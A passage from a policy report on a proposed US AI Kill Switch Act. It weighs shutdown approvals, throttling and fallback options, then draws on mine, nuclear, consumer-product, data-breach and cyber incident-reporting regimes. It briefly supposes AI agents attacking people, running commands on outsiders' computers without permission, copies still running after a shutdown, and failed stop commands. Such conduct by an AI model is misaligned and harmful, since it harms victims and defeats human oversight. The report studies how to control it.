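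Requiring two managers to approve a full shutdown would reduce the risk that an attacker could trigger one with stolen logins. Suppose three managers hold the authority, and an attacker has a 2% chance each year of stealing each manager's login. The attacker's chance of being able to shut down the model in a given year is about 6% if one approval is enough and about 0.12% if two are necessary. But if each manager is unreachable 10% of the time, requiring two approvals raises the chance of being unable to approve a real emergency shutdown from 0.1% to 2.8%. These rough figures assume that the thefts are independent, but one convincing fake email might fool two managers. Even so, the company would gain a lot of protection for a small loss of reliability, which it could reduce by adding a fourth manager. To guard against forged orders, it could call Homeland Security back on a number agreed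 in advance.

Critics would rather prevent accidents in other ways. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by lawyers and technologists, recommends rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. CyberScoop adds mandatory red-teaming and clear rules on liability. These measures would make emergencies rarer, but none of them stops a model that is already attacking someone.

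### What if a hospital depends on the model?

A shutdown can do serious harm even when officials are right about the danger. Hospitals and utilities may depend on the model, and a security team may be using it to fight off the same attack that prompted the order. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown controls, but not when issuing individual orders. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but a severe incident could justify a shutdown that did even more damage.

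Switching customers to an earlier version is the bill's best option if that version is safe. It may have the same fault as the current one, especially if the company built both from the same underlying model. It must also work with the customer's software, and the company must keep enough chips ready to run it. Moving customers to a competitor avoids a shared fault, but competitors may lack the capacity. If a developer with 40% of the market shut down, its competitors would need two-thirds more capacity to take on all its customers. Hospitals and utilities should therefore reserve capacity in advance and practice the switch, ideally during the developer's drills.

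Advance notice of a shutdown helps customers finish tasks safely. An agent that stops halfway through changing a water pump's settings might leave the pump in a worse state than before. But the bill requires the company to notify every user, including any criminal whose misuse of the model led to the order. The company should suspend suspicious accounts first and then warn everyone else. Even an hour's notice would help most hospitals, though officials may not be able to wait that long during an attack.

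Throttling works well against harm that depends on speed. An agent guessing passwords at a tenth of its normal rate needs ten hours to do an hour's work, which gives defenders more time. Throttling does little when a model gives someone instructions for making a pathogen, because the instructions are just as dangerous if they arrive ten minutes late. Throttling everyone equally could also make the model useless to a hospital in an emergency.

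A company could keep the service at full speed for hospitals, utilities and security teams while restricting everyone else, much as the Commerce Department let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again before lifting the other restrictions in June. Officials would have to agree on the list of exempt customers before an emergency, since nobody can check thousands of customers overnight. Attackers would try to steal these customers' logins, so those accounts would need closer monitoring than the rest. If the model were attacking people without any user's involvement, officials might have to cut off the hospitals too.

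## What have stop orders, daily fines and fast reporting achieved in other industries?

American mine inspectors have used stop-work orders to get hazards fixed within hours and overdue fines settled within minutes. There is only weak evidence that fines alone make mines safer. Fast reporting seems to work when the rules list specific events and someone is on duty to take the call, and less well when a company must judge whether an event is serious. Few researchers have compared similar companies that are and aren't subject to these powers, so more is known about how the powers go wrong than about how much harm they prevent.

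### Stop orders in mines

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Labor Department, oversees about 12,600 mines. Under the statute as MSHA quotes it, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must decide how much of the mine it affects and order nearly everyone out of that area. Courts can't temporarily suspend such an order under the U.S. Code (2024), so a mine owner has less protection than an AI company would have under the AI Kill Switch Act.

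Inspectors can also close part of a mine if its owner hasn't fixed an ordinary violation by the due date. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued, Terminated, Modified, and Vacated* (2021) describes a mine that fixed a hazard within three hours of such an order, after the repair was five days overdue. But inspectors issued only about 3,500 of these orders from 2013 to September 2019, and more than 50,000 violations were at least a week overdue during that period. The 50,000 figure exaggerates the danger, because a violation counts as overdue until an inspector confirms the repair. Many owners had probably made the repair on time, but inspectors cover large areas and often didn't return by the due date.

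Many stop orders are easy to obey. *Analysis of Fall-Related Imminent Danger Orders in the Metal/Nonmetal Mining Sector* (Hrica, Eiter, Pollard and colleagues, 2020) covers imminent-danger orders from 2010 to 2017 at mines other than coal mines. Most involved a risk of falling, and usually one basic step, such as wearing a harness, would have made the job safe. An AI company ordered to switch off a model may not know how to fix it. The mining record is therefore better evidence for narrow orders with a clear way to lift them than for full shutdowns.

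Stop orders also don't reform a careless company. In 2009 inspectors issued 48 of them at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. The mine kept operating, and an explosion there killed 29 people in April 2010. The federal mine safety agency, MSHA, had a stronger power for mines with a pattern of serious violations, but had not used it in the 32 years before the disaster. Afterward it sent inspectors to 111 troubled mines, where they issued about 200 stop orders and 2,660 citations in five months, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA crackdown yields thousands of citations*. ISHN's *MSHA announces results of 5 months of impact inspections* reports that the inspectors came in unmarked vehicles and seized the mines' phones so that nobody could warn the crews underground. AI inspectors would also need to arrive without warning, because an engineer can move a model to other servers faster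 than a foreman can clean up a mine.

The inspector's presence at the site would be the hardest part of mine safety enforcement to reproduce for AI. After an accident, MSHA can issue another kind of order that puts the affected area under its control, but only if an inspector is at the mine. Inspectors nevertheless issued ten of these orders by phone between 2018 and 2023, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Despite Past Success, MSHA's Mine Emergency Response Preparedness Hampered by Persistent Issues* (2026). An earlier review had warned that an owner who obeys a phone order might have to call off a rescue that an inspector at the mine would have approved. Officials would issue almost every AI shutdown order remotely, and they could make the same mistake by cutting off a security team that was using the model to stop an attack. They should therefore question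 the company's engineers on an open line before choosing a measure.

A closed mine also stays closed, whereas a copy of a model may keep running somewhere else. But there are so few frontier developers that officials could get to know each one far better than an inspector can know a mine. Inspectors spent an average of 224 hours at each coal mine in fiscal 2025, according to MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026). Spending that long at each of five developers would take 1,120 hours, which is less than one full-time inspector works in a year.

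### Do fines make mines safer?

A mine operator that fails to correct a violation on time can owe up to $9,820 a day under the federal regulation *Determination of penalty amount; special assessment* (eCFR). The maximum for most single violations is $90,649, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Existing and Inflation-Adjusted Penalties*.

NPR and the trade publication Mine Safety and Health News used 20 years of federal records on fines, payments, violations and injuries to examine what happened at mines while they were behind on their fines. They excluded debts less than 90 days old. GBH's *Coal Mines Keep Operating Despite Injuries, Violations and Millions in Fines* (2014) reports that 2,700 owners owed nearly $70 million. Their mines had injury rates 50% higher than those of mines that paid, and 25 workers died in accidents at them during those years. One Kentucky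 owner's mines produced more than $89 million worth of coal while their fines went unpaid.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General later reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Its *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine* (2019) examined more than $1 billion in fines from 2000 to 2017 and found no correlation between paying fines and safety. The companies with the most severe accidents had paid more than 99% of their fines.

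Most of this conflict arises because NPR compared injury rates, while the auditors compared the average number of severe accidents per company. A company with 50 mines will have more accidents than a company with one, and will usually have a few unpaid citations among its thousands, so the 99% group may just contain the largest companies. The auditors' better evidence is that 73% of companies that paid had severe violations again in later years, compared with 77% of those that didn't.

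Neither investigation shows whether fines deter violations, because both compared fined companies that paid with fined companies that didn't. Poor management might explain both a mine's unsafe conditions and its unpaid fines, in which case collecting the money wouldn't make anyone safer.

Changes in total fines are another clue. Congress and MSHA raised fines sharply after three fatal accidents in 2006. The figures below come from MSHA. The injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time miners work in a year.

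| Fiscal years | Average fines assessed per year | Injury rate at start and end | Average yearly fall in injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | $26 million | 5.07 to 3.72 | 5.0% |
| 2006 to 2012 | $140 million | 3.72 to 2.65 | 5.5% |
| 2012 to 2018 | $72 million | 2.65 to 2.08 | 4.0% |
| 2018 to 2025 | $57 million | 2.08 to 1.77 | 2.3% |

(Each average leaves out the starting year.) Fines rose more than fivefold after 2006, but injuries fell only slightly faster than before. Injuries have fallen more slowly since fines came down, which might mean that the fines had helped, or just that the easiest improvements came first. Better equipment, more inspections and the decline of coal mining also affected these numbers. The higher fines may have had a modest effect on injuries, but not a dramatic one.

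The evidence for publicity is stronger. Since 2010, US law has required companies listed on the country's stock exchanges to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although MSHA already published the same information online. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Hans Christensen and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with other mines before and after the change, and found that citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%. The law also requires a listed company to tell investors within four business days if it receives an imminent-danger order. A similar rule for AI shutdown orders would cost almost nothing, and it would apply to Anthropic if the company goes ahead with its planned stock offering.

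### Closing a mine to collect a fine

MSHA collected about 90% of the fines it assessed from 2000 to 2017 but struggled to collect the rest. NPR found that in 34 cases where the government had gone to court or negotiated a settlement, owners had paid only $783,000 of the $5.8 million they owed, or 13%. Many of these companies had few assets or had hidden who controlled them. But even mines owned by Jim Justice, a billionaire who later became governor of West Virginia, added $1.38 million in new unpaid fines in the two years after NPR's investigation, according to GBH's *Billionaire Gubernatorial Candidate Owes $15 Million in Taxes and Fines* (2016).

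Closing the mine worked much faster. Two weeks after NPR's report, MSHA cited a Tennessee coal mine for $30,000 in overdue fines and gave its owner two weeks to pay. When he didn't, inspectors shut the mine, and the company agreed to a payment plan within 40 minutes, according to Michigan Public's *Regulators Take Action Against Delinquent Mines* (2015). In 2018 MSHA began closing mines over unpaid fines more often. By that October, 49 companies had paid or agreed to pay $5.2 million, and ten of the 12 mines it had closed were open again, according to MSHA's *Strengthened Enforcement Initiative Produces Outstanding Fines From 49 Mine Operators* (2018). These numbers are small, and the legal basis is doubtful because the statute doesn't expressly allow MSHA to close a mine over an unpaid fine.

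In these cases, officials used stop orders to enforce fines, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act relies on fines to enforce stop orders. The mining record offers much less support for that approach. An inspector can see whether a mine has stopped, and the miners can refuse to go back in. If an AI company refused to switch off its model, officials would need a similarly physical means of enforcement, such as ordering the cloud company that runs the servers to shut the model down.

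Fines should be easier to collect from a frontier developer than from a small coal company, because the developer has large assets that are hard to hide. But an AI company might still evade enforcement by moving a restricted model to an affiliate. The auditors found similar loopholes in mining, where about 4,000 operators with unpaid fines could have opened a new mine without consequence, and an owner could sell a mine and leave the debt behind.

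### Fifteen minutes to report a mine accident

Twelve miners died after the Sago mine in West Virginia exploded on January 2, 2006. The company took about two hours to reach the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration. The government then replaced a vague duty to call "immediately" with a 15-minute limit. A faster call would have helped at Sago only if the rest of the response had been faster too, because rescue teams didn't enter the mine until about 11 hours after the explosion.

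| Industry | First notice | What starts the clock | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | 15 minutes | The operator knows, or should know, of an accident | Within ten working days |
| Nuclear plants (limits set in 2000) | 1, 4 or 8 hours | The event, or the declaration of an emergency | Within 60 days of discovery |
| Consumer products | 24 hours | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is hazardous | Full report after the first one |
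| Personal data in the EU | 72 hours | Becoming aware of the breach | In stages, as facts emerge |
| Critical infrastructure (2022 US law; no settled rule as of June 2026) | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred; the payment | Updates as facts emerge |

The mining rule works with such a short time limit because it leaves little to interpret. eCFR's *Notification, Investigation, Reports and Records of Accidents, Injuries, Illnesses, Employment* lists 12 kinds of accident, many of which a supervisor could identify by timing the event. An underground fire counts if nobody puts it out within ten minutes of discovering it, and a rock burst counts if it disrupts work for more than an hour. The owner also can't alter the site until the investigations end, except to rescue someone, remove an imminent danger or save equipment. "Loss of control" in the AI bills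 is harder to identify than these accidents, and a company's lawyers could debate at length whether it had happened. An AI law could use the same kind of test as the mining rule by requiring a call whenever an agent runs commands on an outsider's computer without permission, or a stop command fails for more than ten minutes.

Even the mining rule lets a company investigate before it calls to report an accident, but only in good faith and without delay. A federal review commission accepted this in a case about the Sago Mine, according to Fisher Phillips' *Commission decides Sago Mine case accident reporting requirements*. A company that calls late about a death or a life-threatening accident faces a fine of at least $7,555. That is tiny for a frontier developer, but a minimum prevents officials from waiving the fine entirely.

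The rules have also made it clearer whom to call. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), companies had to phone their district office and try headquarters if they couldn't get through. The current rule gives one toll-free number. A clear contact matters because reports can otherwise sit unread, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did for more than a day in a tip inbox.

Fast reporting achieves little if nobody follows it up. The 2026 audit found that about 1,930 of more than 3,650 accident events from 2018 to 2023 had no investigation details in MSHA's database. MSHA doesn't have to investigate every accident, so some of these gaps may be harmless. But about 120 of the cases with no details involved deaths, and for more than 75 of those MSHA couldn't produce the required documents. Regulators use such records to find patterns, so an AI agency that answered every call but kept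 poor records could miss the same fault at a second company.

### How nuclear plants sort their reports

During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant staff phoned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office shortly after 7 a.m. and got an answering service. The commission now staffs an operations center day and night, and in 2000 it settled on three time limits for urgent notices.

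A nuclear plant must call its regulator within one hour of declaring an emergency, and must notify state and local officials even sooner. It has four hours if, for example, the reactor shuts down automatically while running. It has eight hours for conditions that matter but rarely need an immediate decision, such as a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. A written report on the more significant events is due within 60 days. Smaller problems, such as a leaking valve or a mislabeled switch, go into the plant's own records, which can grow by thousands of entries a year. Inspectors read those records at the plant, so the regulator's headquarters doesn't need to review them.

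The commission sorts events by how severe they are and by how soon someone outside the plant might have to act. This lets it collect reports of minor events without being overwhelmed. The 2000 revision gave plants more time to report several kinds of event that had turned out not to need a quick response. A plant can also withdraw a report if it later finds that nothing reportable happened, so it has less reason to wait until it is sure before reporting.

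The four- and eight-hour limits start when the event happens. A nuclear plant can meet them because operators watch its instruments around the clock and the warning signs are well understood. AI companies are far from being able to detect incidents this quickly, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Medicare breach shows, so for now their limits would have to start when they discover an incident.

The other difference is that each nuclear plant has resident inspectors, who work there full time. An industry group petitioned the commission in 2018 to abolish the non-emergency calls, arguing partly that these inspectors already hear about such events. That argument is reasonable for a nuclear plant but would make no sense for an AI developer, where no government inspector is present and the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation. The nuclear limits may change, because in May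 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the commission's rules.

### Consumer products: a 24-hour rule that companies often break

US companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. If the evidence is unclear, they can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

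The commission's rules also specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, which the AI bills do not. A company is considered to have the information once it reaches an employee who can reasonably be expected to understand its importance. The commission then normally allows no more than five days for the information to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. Congress could copy these rules almost word for word for AI incidents, but with a limit shorter than five days.

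Some large companies have still reported very late. Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, agreed in 2018 to pay $27.25 million, the commission's largest civil penalty at the time. It had received reports of 150 fires in one line of vehicles, including one that killed a 15-year-old, before it reported the hazard. Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million in 2023, of which $16 million was for reporting late. It began receiving reports in December 2018 that its treadmill could pull people underneath, but did not report this until March 2021, after more than 150 incidents and a child's death. The Chinese appliance maker Gree paid $15.45 million in 2016 over dehumidifiers that caught fire. Prosecutors later said it had known of the hazard for months before reporting it.

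These fines were small for the companies. Peloton's equaled about two days of revenue, and Polaris's less than that. The commission can't impose much more, because the law caps the total for a related series of violations at $17.15 million. Criminal cases have led to heavier penalties. Gree agreed in 2021 to pay $91 million to settle one, and in 2023 a jury convicted two executives of its American business of failing to report. Both were sentenced to more than three years in prison. The risk of prison is more likely to worry a manager deciding whether to report than a fine equal to two days of the company's revenue. It is too early to tell whether these convictions have made other companies report sooner, and nobody knows how many hazards companies never report.

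The commission also rewards companies that act quickly. Under its Fast Track program, a company that reports a problem and is ready to start a recall within 20 working days avoids a preliminary finding by the commission's staff that its product is hazardous. Companies value this because such a finding could help people who sue them. Similarly, an AI company that reports a loss of control on the first day and contains it could avoid a formal finding. But containment would be harder to confirm than with a recalled treadmill, which is safe once its owner unplugs it. Other copies of an AI system could still be running, so officials would have to check that the company had contained every copy before agreeing to forgo the finding.

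### Data breaches: what 72 hours produced in Europe

Since May 2018, organizations in the EU have had 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to tell their national regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. They can send details in stages and must explain any delay. The maximum fine for breaking this rule is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

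Companies were much slower to report breaches before the rule took effect. The security firm Redscan obtained records of 182 breaches that businesses had reported to Britain's data regulator in the preceding year. On average, the businesses took 60 days to discover a breach and another 21 to report it, and fewer than a quarter would have met the 72-hour limit. Discovery also took longer than reporting in the Medicare breach.

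The rule also produced many minor reports. Four months after it began, Britain's regulator was getting about 500 calls a week, and roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to its staff that they had nothing to report. The regulator complained that some organizations were reporting just to be safe. Reports across Europe have kept increasing, averaging 443 a day in the year to January 2026, up 22% from the year before, according to the law firm DLA Piper. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the duty to breaches that pose a high risk and extending the deadline to 96 hours, which suggests it thought regulators were receiving too many reports of little value.

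Over-reporting on this scale is unlikely with AI, because the EU rule covers millions of organizations while an AI law would cover perhaps a dozen. A vague definition could still lead to too many reports, but the British experience suggests that letting companies phone an official to ask whether an incident qualifies would be a cheap remedy.

Fines for late reporting have been modest. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 after the company's American staff recognized a possible breach on January 3, 2019, but didn't tell the data protection officer of its Irish subsidiary until January 7. Twitter reported it on January 8. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known by January 3, so the company couldn't benefit from its own slow communication. That reasoning would have counted against OpenAI,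 whose leaders didn't hear what one of their teams had seen in May.

Some evidence suggests that telling victims about a data breach reduces harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft before and after American states adopted breach notification laws, which they did in different years. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. That is a small effect, and it comes from laws that require notice to the people affected, which none of the AI reporting duties does.

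### Cyber incidents: a law still waiting for its rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires operators of essential services, such as power and water companies, to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. It is the closest American model for AI reporting, because the incidents involve software and the reports go to CISA, the agency that would run the AI Kill Switch Act. But companies don't have to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and postponed the rule to May 2026.

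CISA missed that date too, and the main difficulty has been deciding what the rule should cover. In June, Khan (2026) wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after the law passed. Khan was criticizing OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, which uses the term "critical safety incident" but doesn't settle what counts as one. CISA's draft would have covered about 316,000 organizations and produced an estimated 210,000 reports through 2033, at a total cost to companies and the government of $2.6 billion, or about $12,000 a report. Industry groups objected that the draft covered too many companies and incidents.

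An AI rule would avoid most of the argument about who has to report, because there are so few developers. The argument about what to report would be worse, since people disagree even about computer break-ins, which they have studied for decades. Congress could shorten the delay by writing a few clear triggers into the law. Companies would then have to report an agent's break-in or a failed shutdown from the first day, while officials worked out the rest.

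The 2022 law is more lenient than any of the AI bills. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can sue to enforce the subpoena. The law sets no fine for failing to report. It also stops regulators from using a company's report to punish it, much as Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would. Whether this approach persuades companies to be open won't be clear until the reporting duty has been in force for a while.

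Congress gave CISA three and a half years to write its rule on cyber incidents, and CISA missed that deadline. It may well also miss the 90-day deadline that the AI Kill Switch Act would set for its rule on shutdown controls.
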